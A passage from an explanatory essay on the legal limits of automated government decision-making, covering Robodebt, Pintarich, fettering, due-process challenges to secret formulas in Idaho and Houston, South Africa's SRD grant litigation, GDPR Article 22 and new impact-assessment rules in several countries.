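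Australian social security law has no such limit. A 2001 provision, quoted by the OAIC, lets the head of the department use computer programs for any decision that an officer could make. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) sets stricter requirements for agencies that want new legislation. The law must expressly authorise software to make a decision and name someone, usually a minister or agency head, who is ultimately responsible for it. Agencies should also take legal advice before automating anything that involves discretion. Among older laws, the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counts 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automation, some with safeguards and some without.

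Legal permission to use a computer doesn't make the rule it applies lawful. Robodebt was unlawful despite the 2001 provision, because averaging incomes broke the rules for calculating benefits.

A harder problem arises when software produces a result that no official intended. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, including A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An official keyed some details into a template, and the system sent a letter he had not read. According to the letter, the office would accept A$839,115.43, interest included, which would have cancelled about A$318,000 of the debt. Mr Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him he still owed most of the interest.

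In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority thought Mr Pintarich had read the letter correctly, but held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

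Justice Kerr dissented. The official had the authority to cancel the interest and was doing his ordinary work, and anyone who received the letter would have taken it for a decision. Kerr thought an agency should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what its official had in mind. He also doubted the majority's expectation that such cases would be rare, because agencies were increasingly relying on automated systems.

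The majority's test could also make it harder for people to challenge a letter. Under Australia's main judicial review statute, a person can ask a court to review a "decision" and request written reasons for it. If no official thought about the case, the agency could argue that there is no decision to review. Laws that treat a program's output as an official's decision prevent this argument, but the tax provision did not mention computers. Kerr's approach seems better suited to automation, although it would hold agencies to some clerical mistakes.

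### Must an official keep an open mind?

When the law gives officials discretion, they have to use it. An official who follows a policy so rigidly that no argument could change the result *fetters* that discretion, and a court can set the decision aside.

The leading British case is *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970). The Board could give grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal and ruled that an agency handling many applications may adopt a precise policy, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

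This reasoning allows officials to follow a score most of the time. Suppose the heating law lets officials waive the income limit for hardship, and the agency scores each request from 1 to 10 and advises refusal below 6. Ms Varga scores 4 and sends a letter about her medical costs. An official who considers the letter and still refuses has acted lawfully. But if the software blocks waivers for scores below 6, or a manager has told staff never to grant one, her letter can't make any difference and the refusal is unlawful.

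It is harder to tell whether officials are still considering the pleas when they can override the score but hardly ever do. If they never overrode it in 5,000 cases, a court might suspect that they had stopped considering the pleas, but they might have considered every one and agreed with the score. Evidence that they spent only 20 seconds on each case would be more convincing.

The rule against fettering applies only where the law gives officials a choice. After Australia's Parliament changed "must" to "may" in April 2022, officials could choose whether to cancel payments, and they acted unlawfully by not making that choice. But in aged care, the Ombudsman accepted that the law does not let officials replace the software's result. Someone challenging their funding level would have to show that the assessor recorded the wrong facts, that the software departs from the rules, or that the rules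 are invalid.

American law gives agencies more freedom to settle questions in advance. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a table that the Social Security Administration uses to decide whether suitable jobs exist for disability claimants of a given age, education, work experience and physical ability. The agency had adopted the table through public rulemaking, and claimants could still dispute the facts about themselves or argue that the table did not fit their case. An agency that buys a secret formula and applies it without public rulemaking or a chance for claimants to object can't confidently rely on this ruling.

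In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court required a written warning about the limits of COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, and allowed judges to consider its score when sentencing, but not as the deciding factor. That restriction on judges resembles the rule against fettering, but it is difficult to enforce because a judge can easily write that the score was not decisive and a defendant has almost no way to prove otherwise.

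### What reasons and hearing does the agency owe?

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without *due process*, which usually means notice and a fair chance to respond. Property includes benefits that a person is legally entitled to. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much process an agency must provide by weighing the person's interest against the government's and considering how much an additional safeguard would reduce the risk of error.

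Suppose the heating agency refuses 10,000 claims a year, and sending each refused person a letter listing their data would lead it to correct 300 wrong refusals, each worth €540 a year. Claimants would gain €162,000, so the letters would be worth sending if each cost less than about €16. Judges don't calculate so exactly, and the harm to someone who can't heat their home is greater than the money they lose.

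Idaho used a statistical formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Many people's budgets fell in 2011, and the state's letters did not adequately explain why. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In 2015, a federal appeals court in *K.W. v. Armstrong* upheld an order protecting people who had received inadequate notices. A year later, the trial court found that the formula itself was so unreliable that it violated due process. The state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it had collected to build the formula because of errors and missing information. Clearer letters would not have fixed this problem, because the budgets would still have been arbitrary.

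Houston's school district judged its teachers by scores from a company called SAS, which calculated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its method secret, so teachers could not check their scores. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake, because changing one teacher's score could alter those of others.

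In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go to trial. He did not order SAS to reveal its method, reasoning that if an agency can't use a secret method fairly, the remedy is to stop the agency from using it. He rejected the teachers' separate argument that using the scores was irrational. The test for irrationality is lenient, and a weak method can pass it even when the procedure around it is unfair. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, so there was never a final judgment that it had broken the law.

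Applicants for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant could see the rule but couldn't present evidence against the result. The grant pays R370 a month to adults with almost no income. Software checked applicants against government databases and their bank accounts, and disqualified those with deposits above R624 in a month, even if the money was a loan or belonged to a relative. Applicants could appeal, but the regulations barred them from submitting new evidence.

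In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court of South Africa declared both checks invalid. It defined income as money that someone receives regularly from work, business or investments. If a court read the heating law the same way, Ms Varga would probably win her argument about her son's bonus. The court also removed the word "not" from the appeal rule so people could submit new evidence. The government had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

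The evidence of error was strong, though it doesn't show exactly how many people the software wrongly refused. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date. A team that included Treasury staff had estimated in 2021 that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people were wrongly rejected, but that was before the government introduced stricter rules in April 2022. Approvals then fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month. Automation can't explain the whole fall, because the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 (it later raised the limit to R624).

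The High Court could have chosen a narrower remedy that the applicants had proposed as an alternative, under which the agency would ignore the bank check only until it fixed specific faults. That might have preserved a useful defence against fraud in a programme with millions of applicants. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that such automated processes are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring.

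The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the applicants argued that the system's rates of error and rejected appeals were a sign of systemic failure (Roberts, 2026). The government warned that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, GroundUp reported in *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. But the order covers much more than the automated checks, including the size of the grant. The judges had not yet ruled when allAfrica published *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* in late November. An appeal normally suspends such an order in South Africa, so people may still be losing the grant because of the checks.

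### When does a score count as the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The article covers coded rules as well as learned models. An agency may argue that it does not apply because the agency's software only gives advice. Governments can still authorise automated benefit decisions by law if they also provide suitable safeguards.

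European data-protection regulators said in 2018 that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result, so a signature alone is not enough. An Australian aged-care delegate would not meet this requirement because the delegate has to accept the software's funding level.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 of the GDPR covers some credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without legal protection, because SCHUFA would deny having made a decision and the lender would not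 know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency that buys a risk score and nearly always follows it. But the court did not say how often the agency would have to follow the score. An official who agrees with it in 98 of 100 cases may be copying it or may have checked each case independently. It is also unclear whether selecting someone for a benefit review affects them seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The argument that it does is much stronger if the agency suspends payments during the review.

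In February 2025, the court ruled on what people can learn about such a score. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but just handing over a complicated formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

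This gives Europeans a stronger right to information than the Houston teachers had, but an explanation can satisfy the ruling without revealing a mistake in the data, such as the wrong job for Ms Varga's son. To find that mistake, she could use her separate GDPR right to see her data.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit objected that officials used a program called Chinook to process applications. The judge held that an officer had made the decision, even if software had assembled some of the material, and that the court should ask only whether the decision was reasonable on the record. If an AI summary leaves out an asylum seeker's second arrest, a court that takes this approach can still find the arrest in the transcript. But it is unlikely to investigate whether the same tool has misled officials in hundreds of other cases.

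Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection provisions took effect in February 2026, allows most automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so they will cover many disability decisions but probably not a simple income test. A decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means.

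The EU may revise Article 22 as well. The European Commission has proposed rewording it as part of a wider package of changes to digital laws. As of July 2026, that package still had to go through the legislative process, and disagreement among member states had delayed it, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### What must an agency do before it uses a tool?

Court cases usually begin after software has harmed someone. Newer rules require agencies to look for problems in advance.

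| Jurisdiction | Main requirements | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal) | Published impact assessment; safeguards that increase with risk | In force since 2019, revised in 2025 |
| European Union | Risk controls, human oversight and explanations for high-risk AI | Main duties for benefits tools apply from 2 December 2027 |
| United States (federal) | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals for high-impact AI | In force; agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
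| Australia (federal) | Disclosure in privacy policies | Starts on 10 December 2026; wider framework still planned |

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers tools that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. An agency answers a questionnaire about the tool and its effects, and the answers place the tool in one of four impact levels. Software may decide alone at the lowest level, but a person must make the final decision at the two highest. The agency must also give notice, explain decisions and test for bias, and higher-risk tools need outside review. The directive is an internal government policy, so breaking it does not automatically give an affected person a claim in court.

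Compliance with the directive appears to have been poor. By 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had found about 300 automated tools in the Canadian government, but the public register contained fewer than 20 impact assessments. Some of the other tools did not need an assessment, because the directive does not apply to every tool and exempts many older ones. But the gap is too large for outsiders to assume that agencies assessed every tool they should have.

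The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, resist automation bias and override its output. Public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they use it. People affected by a decision based on the system can ask for an explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision.

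The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them for benefits tools until December 2027. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. A person whom an AI tool wrongly refuses benefits next spring will therefore not yet be protected by those duties, although the Act keeps its risk-based approach, as *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a European Robodebt could fall outside the AI Act, but the GDPR would still apply.

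American federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. For "high-impact" AI, they must test the tool before use, write an impact assessment, monitor results, train staff, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The requirements apply only if the tool's output is a principal basis for the decision, so they often won't apply to a tool that only ranks cases. The memorandum does not cover state care budgets or city teachers, so it would not have helped the people in the Idaho and Houston cases.

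Australia's new disclosure duty is narrower. Organisations must state in their privacy policies what personal information their software uses, and which kinds of significant decision it makes or substantially informs. Breaches can lead to civil penalties, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). But Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) points out that organisations don't have to notify individuals, and that the duty doesn't give anyone a right to contest a decision. Ms Varga could learn from such a policy that the agency uses software on claims like hers, but not why it refused hers.

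The OAIC found that few Australian agencies with power to automate decisions confirmed that they did so, even though agencies already had to publish information about how they make decisions. Under the same freedom of information law, an agency may not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if knowing the rule would have let the person lawfully avoid the disadvantage. This might help a man who would have asked his employer to pay a bonus in instalments, but not someone whose age raises their risk score.

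In July 2026, the Australian government said that the Attorney-General would develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies, as iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended a legal framework three years earlier. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* on 7 September. According to her announcement, it would provide transparency, human override of high-risk decisions and a right to quick review. Such bills rarely pass without government support. This one would cover all federal agencies, while the government's repair of the aged-care system covers only that programme.

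### Is existing law enough?

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American administrative law can accommodate machine learning. Officials choose the model's goal and remain responsible for it, so Coglianese and Lehr see using a model as closer to using a measuring instrument than to giving away power. If a model makes fewer mistakes than officials do, that can count in the agency's favour under the *Mathews* test. They also think an agency can usually justify a model by explaining its purpose, data and test performance, without explaining every weight.

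American law has one set of protections for making general rules, such as public comment, and another for deciding individual cases, such as a hearing. Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that software can bypass both, because a programmer who misreads a law in effect makes a new rule without public comment, and the program then applies it to people who have had no hearing. Her main example was a Colorado benefits system into which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules. She proposed recording which rules the software applied in each case, testing the software publicly, and requiring hearing officers to explain why they relied on the computer.

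Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, warns in *Algorithmic Rule by Law* (2025) that automation can let the executive impose its own reading of the law on everyone at once, while weakening the officials and courts that might resist. She considers the GDPR and the AI Act inadequate because they rely too much on individuals to enforce their rights and on agencies' own technical checks.

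The American cases mostly support Coglianese and Lehr's claim about legal doctrine. The teachers in Houston and the disabled people in Idaho relied on a constitutional guarantee that is not specific to algorithms. In Arkansas, people whose home-care hours fell after the state adopted an algorithm won their case because officials had not properly consulted the public. The Arkansas case also supports Citron's concern that software can change a rule without the usual procedure, although existing law provided the remedy.

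The Federal Court of Australia's established idea of a decision did not easily cover an automated letter. Parliament can solve this by adding a sentence to each statute rather than rebuilding the law, but someone has to identify which statutes lack that sentence.

Smuha's objection is strongest on enforcement. The court rejected Idaho's formula in 2016, five years after budgets fell, although an earlier order protected many people in the meantime. South Africa's stricter grant rules date from April 2022, and the courts have still not finally decided whether they are lawful. Civil-liberties lawyers, a teachers' union and campaign groups brought these cases, and few people who have lost a small benefit could pay for such a lawsuit themselves. The rule against fettering already applied to Australia's unlawful payment cancellations, but a court could have stopped them sooner only if someone affected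 had known that an official was supposed to make a choice.
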